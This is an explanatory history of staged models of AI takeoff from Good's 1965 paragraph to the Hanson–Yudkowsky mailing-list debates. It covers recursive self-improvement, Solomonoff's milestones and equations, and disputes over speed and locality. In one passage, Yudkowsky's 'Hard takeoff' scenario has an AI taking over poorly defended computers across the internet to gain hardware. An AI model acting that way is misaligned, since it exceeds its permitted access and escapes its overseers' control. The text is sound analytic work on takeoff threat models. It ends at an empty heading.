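# Staged models of AI takeoff and the disputes over them, 1965 to 2026

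## What a staged model of AI takeoff is

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A staged model describes that transition as an ordered series of steps. In the shortest version, people build a machine about as capable as themselves, the machine improves itself or designs a better one, and humans fall behind. The British statistician I. J. Good described such a series in one paragraph in 1965. Others have since turned it into engineering plans, dated forecasts, philosophical arguments and jokes, often without saying which they were writing, and critics have often mistaken one kind for another.

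### The basic terms

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is a machine able to learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist whose writings are central to the dispute, explains the word "general" by comparing humans with animals in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was specialised like the bees, since it could only play chess.

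**Takeoff** starts somewhere around AGI, but people define both its start and its end differently, so two people could predict the same events and still report different takeoff times. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, puts the end at a system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts it at a machine vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The start depends on what people mean by AGI. The researcher Ajeya Cotra observes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by the term, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer.

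A **soft takeoff**, by LessWrong's definition, lasts years or decades. One might happen if an AI could design better chips but had to wait two years for each new factory. A **hard takeoff**, or "foom", lasts minutes, days or months. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes to itself that it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. If ten thousand times the hardware makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years of work shrinks to five, and each improvement also runs on all the new hardware and speeds up the next one.

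Bostrom uses different time ranges. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore hard by LessWrong's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Ben Goertzel, who builds AGI systems, uses the term "semi-hard takeoff" for one that takes a few years and involves people and institutions.

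**Recursive self-improvement** is a process in which each improvement to an AI raises its ability to make the next one. *Hard takeoff* compares it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner of a one-unit bond spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, $y = mt$, where $m$ is the yearly rate and $t$ the time in years. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the holding grows in proportion to its size, $dy/dt = my$, which gives $y = e^{mt}$. At 10% a year for fifty years, one unit earns 5 units of interest if the interest is spent, and grows to about 148 units if it is continuously reinvested.

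Human research already works partly this way, because knowledge makes it easier to get more knowledge, but the brains doing the research stay the same. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, calls this weak self-improvement, and reserves "strong" for a process whose results also make the improver smarter. He expects strong self-improvement either to stall quickly or to accelerate rapidly, and thinks gradual improvement would need improbable luck. The equation alone doesn't establish that, since $m$ can be any number. Yudkowsky himself notes in the 2013 report that productivity growth of 0.75% a year is exponential but slow.

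The improving system also does not have to be a single machine. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that the engineer Eric Drexler sees a continuum between the whole world working to improve a system and a lone system improving itself with almost no outside help.

A **seed AI** is Yudkowsky's term for an initial AI built to improve itself up to and past human level. It might begin by speeding up one of its own search routines, using a measure its programmers supplied, and much later redesign the way it learns. In the 2002 paper, the programmers do nearly all the important work early on, and Yudkowsky rejects the hope of bootstrapping from an unintelligent core. LessWrong's later wiki entry, *Seed AI*, describes a program that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". The AI starts out weak in both accounts, but the wiki entry leaves out the programmers' role.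 The objection that it is absurd for a feeble program to make itself a genius unaided is therefore a good one against the wiki's version, but it does not address the paper's.

An **intelligence explosion** is growth in machine intelligence that feeds on itself, as when machine A designs a smarter machine B, which designs a still smarter C. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a general economic speedup. In a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, software copies of human brains do the work and the economy doubles within months. None of the minds in the model is smarter than a person, so there is no intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

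### Three questions inside "fast takeoff"

LessWrong's wiki defines a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local, but a person can expect a takeoff to have one of these properties without the others.

Bostrom measures the length of a takeoff in clock time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses growth in the world economy, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is relative, since the economy still ends up doubling in a year. Cotra notes that even on the slow view, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years.

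A takeoff is local if one project outgrows the rest of the world. Whether that happens depends largely on whether improvements spread. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky wrote that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3% because China was importing knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, kept pulling away from chimpanzees because the genes for better brains did not cross between the species. In his most local scenario, a few secretive projects write code that is useless in one another's systems, so a lead of seven days can grow into a gap no rival can close. In his most global scenario, many projects have AIs similar enough to trade code, and no single part can take off by itself.

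Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this question more than over speed when they exchanged blog posts on takeoff in 2008. Hanson doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* says it is inaccurate to claim he expected AI capabilities to grow slowly.

A takeoff is continuous if ability grows without a sudden jump. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If the best chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one was suddenly 500 points better, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. The measure depends on which past trend is extended. Someone in 1800 who extended the trend of the 1700s would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution, even without a break in the curve.

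Smooth growth can be extremely fast. Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times the size of the last. The count doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late and held the reaction back. Had the prompt neutrons alone reached the same factor, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Both curves are smooth, and an operator could have shut down only one of them in time. (Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that minds behave like uranium. He wants a simple case of growth that feeds on itself.)

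The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine whether it is continuous or local. In an invented example, forty companies in a dozen countries run AI systems that do AI research. A year before the takeoff, each company's systems do about 1/4,000 as much work as all the world's human researchers combined. Their output doubles every month, so it matches the human total in January and reaches 64 times that total in July. Methods leak within a week, so the leader is never more than a week ahead, a lead of about 18% in output. This takeoff is fast because output grows from 1 to 64 times the human total in six months. It is continuous because extending the previous year's trend would have predicted it. It is not local because no company gets far ahead of the others.

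Each answer can change without changing the other two. If the leaks stop in January and the other thirty-nine companies stall, the leader's curve is unchanged, but the takeoff is now local. If output had always doubled every two years instead of every month, the same six doublings would take twelve years. If every company stays at 1 until July and a shared software update then lifts them all to 64 overnight, they still reach 64 in half a year with no winner, but ability has jumped.

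People have seriously held a view close to the original case. Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes an "intelligence combustion" in which growth gradually speeds up until the world economy doubles in between a month and a year, with no single AI contributing more than a small fraction of the progress.

A staged model can also describe a takeoff whose speed differs between stages. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of personal notes, sketches a takeoff that is soft until AI comes close to human generality and hard after that, so calling the whole takeoff "fast" or "slow" would not be useful.

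### Four uses of a list of steps

The series "human-level machine, self-improvement, humans left behind" can do four quite different jobs.

A builder can treat a staged model as a **work plan**. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper comes close to this when it divides the development of a seed AI into "epochs". One of his series tracks how the work of improving the AI is divided between the AI and its programmers. At first the AI does no more than an optimizing compiler, a tool that makes programs run faster without changing their design. Next it improves a handful of its own components, too few to speed up the project. Then it takes over a significant share of the work, though the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. In the fourth epoch it makes the same kind of improvements as the programmers, who are still better at making them. The series would help a programmer tell how far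 the project has got, but it has no dates, and Yudkowsky assumes for the purpose, without proving it, that general intelligence is a solvable problem.

A **forecast** attaches dates or probabilities to the steps, such as human-level programming by 2030 and self-improvement by 2031. A text can mention a year without forecasting it. Cotra, for example, supposes that an AI automates the intellectual work of scientists in 2028 so that she can compare what people with different views expect to happen next.

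In an **argument**, the steps are premises, and each has to support the next. The philosopher David Chalmers singled out the premise the argument most depends on, the claim that among systems of a certain kind, a gain in intelligence yields an equal gain in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The AI researcher John Storrs Hall looks for a gap in this kind of step. If humans can build a machine equal to themselves, that machine could build another equal, but it does not follow that either could go on improving itself without limit.

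A staged model can also be an **opponent's summary** of someone else's view. In 2008 Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's picture as "primitive AI fooms to sophisticated AI". Yudkowsky replied that this was one of several courses he had in mind, though a major one, so the summary was incomplete more than wrong. Yudkowsky in turn attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson in a footnote to his 2013 report, and admitted that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair account. A parody goes further by describing the steps in words chosen to make them look silly, such as a program that wakes up in a basement on Monday and runs the world by Friday.

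These uses fail for different reasons. If 2031 ends without a self-improving machine, the forecaster was wrong and the builder is late, but the argument is unaffected because it contained no dates. Hall's objection leaves a gap in the argument, but a builder can ignore it and try the next improvement, and a forecaster who extrapolates measured trends may never have relied on the missing premise. A project's running out of money is weak evidence about whether machines can improve themselves. Refuting a parody doesn't refute the original unless someone shows that the original contains the same steps, and showing that a critic misquoted the original doesn't show that the original is sound.

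Yudkowsky discusses a definition by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, on which a program improves itself only if it raises its own Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that could produce it) while cut off from the world. Mahoney's definition implies that this complexity can grow no faster than the logarithm of time. That limit counts against an intelligence explosion only if takeoff requires self-improvement in Mahoney's sense. Yudkowsky sees no reason why inventing powerful technology should require this kind of growth, and an AI that earns money and rents more servers isn't cut off from the world.

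### The people who argued

Much of the early argument took place on e-mail lists. The Extropians list, which dates from the early 1990s, brought together transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Yudkowsky started the SL4 list in 2001. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling a future people can discuss calmly.

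The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, was behind much of the theory. It worried mainly that the first AI to improve itself strongly might determine the future according to whatever goals it happened to have. Outsiders often confused this with the views of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects progress to follow smooth exponential curves. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* recalls assuming that Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple before they spoke in 2008, and that the conversation went badly.

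The AGI builders around Goertzel wanted to get on with making the machines, but they were never a wholly separate camp. Yudkowsky wrote his 2002 paper for a book that Goertzel co-edited, and LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry lists both the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's project, OpenCog, as organisations pursuing a seed AI.

Among economists, Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, has argued longest. He treats AI as an input to the whole economy, much like electricity, and doubts that it will arrive as one invention on one day. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 exchange of blog posts and later rounds. Academic philosophers, chiefly Chalmers and Bostrom, wrote the first careful treatments of the subject for university readers, and focused on which premises the conclusion needs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano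 On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had taken over the case for gradual change from Hanson by 2018, using some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones.

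## The first sequences, 1965 to 1996

The mathematician Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In 1959 Good described the specific mechanism now called an intelligence explosion, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early writing on the subject. By 1996 the idea had grown from a few sentences by Good into a four-line calculation that ended in infinite computer speed.

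### Good's argument

Good made the argument several times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) supposed that once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, people would set it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly" occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

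Three years later, Good (1962) described the stages before that point in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form, so he thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and matching the baby Newton's would add only a small percentage to that cost. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

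The version that people quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper mostly about how brains might represent meaning. The argument takes up one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
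4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's sequence starts at a higher level of ability than most later versions. Its first machine is already far better than the best human at everything, so his paragraph does not cover the step from a human-level machine to that one.

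The definition also supports only one round of redesign. If people built the first machine as well as they could, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can improve on their work. But "ultraintelligent" compares the machine with people, so the definition doesn't establish how hard it would be for the second machine to design a third. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever without reaching 120. The paragraph also doesn't state how long a redesign would take. If each took a decade, a century would produce only ten new models.

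In the 1959 lecture, Good thought an artificial brain would probably not be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones would be very short. He thought simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

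In the 1962 essay he considered how the growth might stop. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, much as companies and countries can be too large. Machines might then be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, and the hope of explosive progress would rest on specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such ceiling. He also wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, but not infinitely fast.

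He presented his dates as guesses. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it was achieved within the next hundred years. That gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. None of these predictions came true, but his argument does not depend on them.

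### Solomonoff's seven milestones

Ray Solomonoff was an American researcher who studied how machines can infer general rules from data. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he divided the development of AI into seven milestones and estimated how long each would take.

| Milestone | What it is | Interval | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer study group, where modern AI began | | 1956 |
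| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely | 1986–2035 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991–2045 |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and absorb most of what is in it | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991–2045 |
| E | Problem-solving ability near a human's, in the fields the machine is for | A few years after C and D | 2001–2055 |
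| F | Capacity near that of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | 2011–2065 |
| G | Capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after F | 2022–2076 |

Solomonoff gave only the intervals. The calendar years come from the notes to an online transcription, whose compiler added up the intervals and counted "a few years" as ten. These dates make the forecast look firmer than it was, because Solomonoff wrote that C and D might follow B in "as little as" five or ten years. If milestone B takes the 2 to 25 years that he thought much more likely, the same method puts milestone G between 2023 and 2051.

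He considered B the worst bottleneck because too few people were working on general theory. The commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply a large store of facts about one field, was drawing graduate students away from it. Attempts to build self-improving programs had so far gone badly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several problem areas, but Lenat had not got it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

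Reaching milestone F does not require a machine smarter than a person. Solomonoff estimated that computer science owed its progress to at most several thousand creative people, so ten thousand copies of a milestone E machine would roughly match them. Training the original would be expensive, but its owners could copy its memory into other machines at little cost. He estimated that making the copies would take about ten years, because hardware prices were halving every four years or so and the artificial computer scientists would help build more of themselves.

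### An equation that reaches infinity

For the last step, from F to G, Solomonoff wrote down a model. It uses these quantities:

- $t$ is the time in years from the start of the model.
- $c$ is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with $c = 1$ at $t = 0$.
- $x$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, with $x = 1$ at $t = 0$.
- $R$ is the rate of spending on machines. At $R = 1$, and at the prices of $t = 0$, one year's spending buys machines equal to the entire human community.
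- $A$ is a constant that sets how fast the community makes computing cheaper.

The community grows at the rate of spending multiplied by what the money buys:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx$$

Computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers, human or artificial:

$$\frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = Ac$$

Solomonoff set $A = (\ln 2)/4 \approx 0.1733$ to fit the record, so that $x$ would double every four years if the community stayed at its original size. When there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, $c = 2$ and doubling takes two years.

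Combining the two equations takes a few lines. Differentiating the spending equation gives $d^2c/dt^2 = R\,dx/dt$. The price equation can also be written $dx/dt = Acx$, so

$$\frac{d^2c}{dt^2} = Ac \cdot Rx = Ac\,\frac{dc}{dt}$$

The right-hand side is the derivative of $Ac^2/2$, and therefore $dc/dt = Ac^2/2 + K$ for some constant $K$. At the start $c$ and $x$ both equal 1, so $dc/dt = R$ and $K = R - A/2$. This gives Solomonoff's third equation:

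$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Because $dc/dt$ depends on $c^2$ and not just on $c$, this growth is faster than exponential. Once $c$ is large, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

The exact time to infinity is $T = \dfrac{2\arctan b}{Ab}$ if $R$ is greater than $A/2$, where $b = \sqrt{|2R/A - 1|}$. If $R$ is less than $A/2$, the inverse hyperbolic tangent replaces the arctangent.

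| $R$ | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

Solomonoff's figures are all about a tenth of a year too long, perhaps because he solved the equation numerically in small steps, but his argument doesn't depend on the difference. More importantly, money has little effect, since cutting the spending a hundredfold delays the infinity by only 17 years.

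Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually indicates that the equations stop being valid as they approach that point. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Several more were in sight, enough to cut the cost by a few more orders of magnitude. He admitted that expecting the trend to continue beyond those was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

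He still used the model. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring this down to 100 million dollars by 2025, the model's starting point. If spending were ten million a year from then on, $R$ would be 0.1 and the infinity would come in about 2036. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high", but thought it very likely that the community could grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years, which he counted as milestone G. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year.

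In this model, predicting hundredfold growth is barely more cautious than predicting infinite growth. With $R = 0.1$, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold, which is about six weeks before it becomes infinite. At the hundredfold point, prices are halving every two weeks, and a dollar buys nearly 9,000 times as much computing as it did at the start. Anyone who accepts Solomonoff's warning about the equations has good reason to doubt them before that point. Tenfold growth is easier to defend, since prices are then halving about every five months.

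In an afterthought to the essay, he revised two of his inputs. Brain-equivalent hardware might cost 3 to 10 times what he had assumed, which would mean a delay of 6 to 13 years if the cost halved every four years. But a machine equal to the whole community might need far less hardware than ten thousand separate brains, because its parts could share all their information, while human scientists have to talk to each other. He thought the two corrections would partly cancel out.

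The equations leave out Milestone C, the self-improving machine. Their artificial researchers become cheaper and more numerous but no smarter. In terms Chalmers introduced much later, the model is closer to a speed explosion than to an intelligence explosion.

### Vinge's essay

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea the name by which it became widely known. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter, and a notice at the top of the essay allowed anyone to copy the whole text. Readers who had never seen Good's paper could find most of its famous paragraph there, including the condition about docility. Vinge thought Good had missed the worst of it, and wrote that such a machine would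 not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge expected greater-than-human minds to create still greater ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued this by analogy, without a calculation. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads, and machines would run such trials much faster still. He also drew a distinction that could not be made in Solomonoff's model, between "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He suspected that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand subjective years would not produce a single human insight.

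Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he also wrote that "maybe it won't happen at all". If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, he argued, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Engineers would then fail to automate the design work that further progress needed, and people would see hardware performance begin to level off in the early 2000s. The revised version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), keeps this passage. In Vinge's account, the runaway depends on machines taking over hardware design, and in 1996 Yudkowsky assumed that they would.

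### Doubling every two subjective years

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing on the Extropians list in November 1996. Yudkowsky, then seventeen, had written that a smarter being has a greater capacity to invent still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Hanson replied that this depends on how quickly the task gets harder. If the difficulty rises steeply enough, smarter beings will take longer to make each improvement, and he thought people knew far too little to rule that out.

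Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered with a sequence that doesn't need anyone to become smarter. Computer power doubles every two years. Once computers reach the level of human researchers and do the research themselves, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the machines experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast and need only one calendar year for the next, followed by six months, three months and so on:

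$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Call the sum $S$. The terms after the first add up to half of $S$, so $S = 2 + S/2$ and $S = 4$. Computer power therefore becomes infinite four years after computers reach human equivalence. Yudkowsky concluded that computers could outpace the difficulty of any task, however it scales, without becoming smarter: "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". He used "Moore's Law" to mean the two-year doubling. The sequence resembles Solomonoff's price equation, with the machines' own speed in place of the size of the research community.

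The arithmetic is right, and a computer of infinite speed would get through any finite computation. But the sequence assumes that each doubling of computer power needs the same two years of thought as the last, and Hanson's objection applies to that assumption. If every doubling needed twice as much thought as the one before, machines that were twice as fast would still take two calendar years over each, as in Moore's law.

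Another subscriber, Hanson (1996), wrote back the next day that computer power does not equal smartness, and that the doubling claim needed a more detailed argument. Someone replied in another *Re:* message (1996) that it did not have to equal smartness, because the scenario starts from computers of roughly human intelligence, and from there speed alone would be enough. If one grants that starting condition, the reply answers Hanson's point about smartness, but it does not address the doubling claim.

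Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was doubling smoothly. He wrote that memory bandwidth was hardly rising and that progress came in jumps. He predicted a jump when massively parallel machines became mainstream, followed by a wait for nanotechnology once chipmakers reached the limits of printing circuits with light. Leitl was wrong that computing had already entered its "saturation zone" in 1996, since chips went on improving for many years. But Yudkowsky's sequence leaves out the possibility of a delay while waiting for a new manufacturing technology.

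### A factory in the loop

To see how much such a delay matters, suppose the first two-year cycle consists of 18 months of thinking and 6 months of manufacture. Each doubling of computer speed halves the thinking time, but manufacture still takes 6 months. The first doubling takes 24 months, the second takes 15, and the third takes 10.5.

| Doubling | Length without a factory | Total time so far | Length with a factory | Total time so far |
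|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 2.00 years | 24 months | 2.00 years |
| 2nd | 12 months | 3.00 years | 15 months | 3.25 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.50 years | 10.5 months | 4.13 years |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 3.88 years | 7.1 months | 5.41 years |
| 10th | 34 hours | 4.00 years | 6 months and a day | 8.00 years |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4.00 years | 6 months | 13.00 years |

After $n$ doublings the total time in years is $3(1 - 2^{-n}) + n/2$. Thinking never takes more than three years in total, but manufacture adds six months to every doubling. Ten doublings take about eight years instead of four. After that the doublings come almost exactly six months apart, so growth is exponential, at a factor of four a year, and never reaches infinity.

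If manufacturing time is ignored, the twentieth doubling takes two minutes. In that time the machines would have to design the new computer, etch its chips, assemble it and move themselves onto it. Solomonoff's model has a milder version of this problem when its prices halve every two weeks, which is less time than it takes to manufacture a modern chip.

The factory removes the infinity, but computers would still be a thousand times faster after eight years and a million times faster after thirteen, which would transform the world. A defender of the original sequence can also say that fast thinkers would redesign the factory. If they cut the manufacturing time by only 10% in each cycle, total manufacturing time would be five years, and the infinity would return at year eight. The vertical curve therefore requires every part of the cycle to keep shrinking towards zero, and a single part with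 a minimum duration, such as a chemical process or a delivery, would rule it out.

### What the retellings kept

Good's paragraph has been quoted more widely than his doubts. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* and organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good* both end the quotation just before the condition about docility. This omission makes the explosion look safer than Good thought it was, but no more certain, since the condition concerns control. An article on the technology site Gizmodo does make it look more certain by calling the paragraph "a simple and elegant proof". Good had put the word "Speculations" in his title, but his use of "unquestionably" partly excuses that reading. His doubts about a possible ceiling and an overgrown brain that cannot organise itself are in the 1962 essay, which these accounts do not quote.

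Solomonoff's own transcriber treated his essay similarly. In the notes at the head of the online text, the transcriber explains milestone G by a growth rate that "diverges to infinity in 11 years", but leaves out Solomonoff's warning about infinities and the factor of 100 that he claimed instead of an infinity.

Yudkowsky's message contained no hedges. He reused the doublings at the start of an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", and they kept circulating without the argument that had produced them. Nine years later, Laurel Papworth, who writes about online communities, passed the lines on to her readers in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), though she was cheerfully unsure how they related to her subject.

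## Mailing-list arguments over self-improving AI, 1998 to 2001

Vinge's essay had supported its fast timescale with an analogy but no calculation, and in 1998 Hanson tried to get the idea examined properly. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate ran on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Much of it became an argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether a self-improving AI would pull ahead suddenly.

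*Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998) responded to a comment by Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement. More was sure that people would build human-level AI, but doubted that it would lead immediately to something drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised and answered it using three quantities. Power is raw computing speed, efficiency is how much intelligence an AI gets out of its power, and intelligence is what lets it improve its efficiency. At what he called the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large.

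Yudkowsky expected an AI to get stuck at first, and later to shoot past human level before it stopped again. He guessed that the jump would come when the AI understood its own architecture. For example, if a crude first design needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain and then became as efficient as a brain, its old level of thinking would take up only 1% of its hardware, and it could use the other 99% to think better. He also described an AI that was efficient from the start and ran on a tenth of a brain's power. It would have no such reserve and might stay at human level for years, though he thought ten years was the upper limit.

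### Hanson's three lessons

Hanson asked the next day what these estimates rested on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence. Humans had been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years, and he drew three lessons from the record:

1. People make the easy, big improvements first. Smarter people can carry out any one improvement more easily, but the improvements that remain are harder.
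2. Growth is social. The whole world economy improves together, and no single creature improves itself.
3. Easy big wins are very rare. Most growth comes from many small improvements.

He asked why an isolated seed AI would find a very long stream of easy big wins in its own design. The lesson about easy wins is a reason to doubt that growth will speed up, the lesson about society is a reason to doubt a local takeoff, and the lesson about rare wins is a reason to doubt a jump.

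Hanson thought historical trends suggested that economic growth would switch from its familiar slow mode to a fast one in about a century and a half. He had described the two modes in a paper published that June, whose abstract is in his *Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*. In the slow mode, people's preference for having things now limits investment, while in the fast mode only the world's wealth limits it.

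### Snaps and bottlenecks

Yudkowsky replied the same day that a seed AI's path would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that progress would be either very easy or very hard, depending on whether each gain in intelligence made the AI efficient enough to keep improving itself. Slow improvement would come only from human help or added computing power. He allowed that a snap might be slow enough for people to watch.

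He also argued that past growth differed in structure from the growth of a seed AI. Evolution improved humans, which is B improving A. Even if humans took control of their own genes, A and B would be improving each other. A seed AI would improve itself, which is C improving C, and he knew of nothing like it in nature.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, answered that cultures can choose to change what adults teach the young, which makes them "as 'self-enhancing' as you like". This is a good reply to the claim that self-enhancement has no precedents. But cultural change is mostly what Yudkowsky later called weak self-improvement, since people's brains stay the same.

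### The evidence each cited

Yudkowsky thought AI research itself had advanced in sudden jumps. He counted five big wins among many failures: the speech-recognition program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and Lenat's Eurisko. Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

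Yudkowsky wrote the page, giving each insight one sentence. He added that general relativity can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand, because it is a big insight into a complex structure. He wrote that this structure is made up of small insights as well as large ones. He thereby conceded a good part of Hanson's point, since a programmer would need the small insights too.

Another subscriber, Peter McCluskey, didn't think the three programs looked like big wins. Research on neural networks had begun in the 1940s, and it was still hard to prove that they had helped. If advances like these produced the singularity, he wrote, the average person would take a century or so to notice. Neural networks did become the basis of modern AI, so Yudkowsky was right about at least one of the three, but they took about seventy years, which makes them a poor example of a snap.

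Yudkowsky's best example of a self-improving program, Eurisko, was awkward for a different reason. Lenat had concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now needed to collect a great many small pieces of knowledge. He was doing this in Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common sense. Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong", arguing that Cyc had failed its major goals. That was some evidence against Lenat's way of storing knowledge, but it didn't show that a few big ideas were enough. Later that month Yudkowsky used Eurisko and AM, Lenat's earlier program, to illustrate a burst of ideas that levels off at a bottleneck.

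Yudkowsky also cited the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, as a sudden leap after a long period of stability. Hanson replied that the leap was sudden only in comparison with a million years. He said the growth rate had jumped, but the number of Cro-Magnons had not risen a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had improved intelligence, and intelligence had then advanced culture and increased the population, but intelligence had not improved itself. I think he was right about that, but it means the Cro-Magnons are not evidence about self-improvement.

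On 17 September Hanson listed ten kinds of growth, including cities, corporations, science and computer hardware, and asked which Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. "None, of course", Yudkowsky replied. He had written a design called "Coding a Transhuman AI" and said he did not need analogies. But nobody had built the design, so his readers had to rely on his judgement of how it would behave. Hanson had real evidence, but it was about systems that might be too different from a seed AI to be relevant.

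### Does feedback force a jump?

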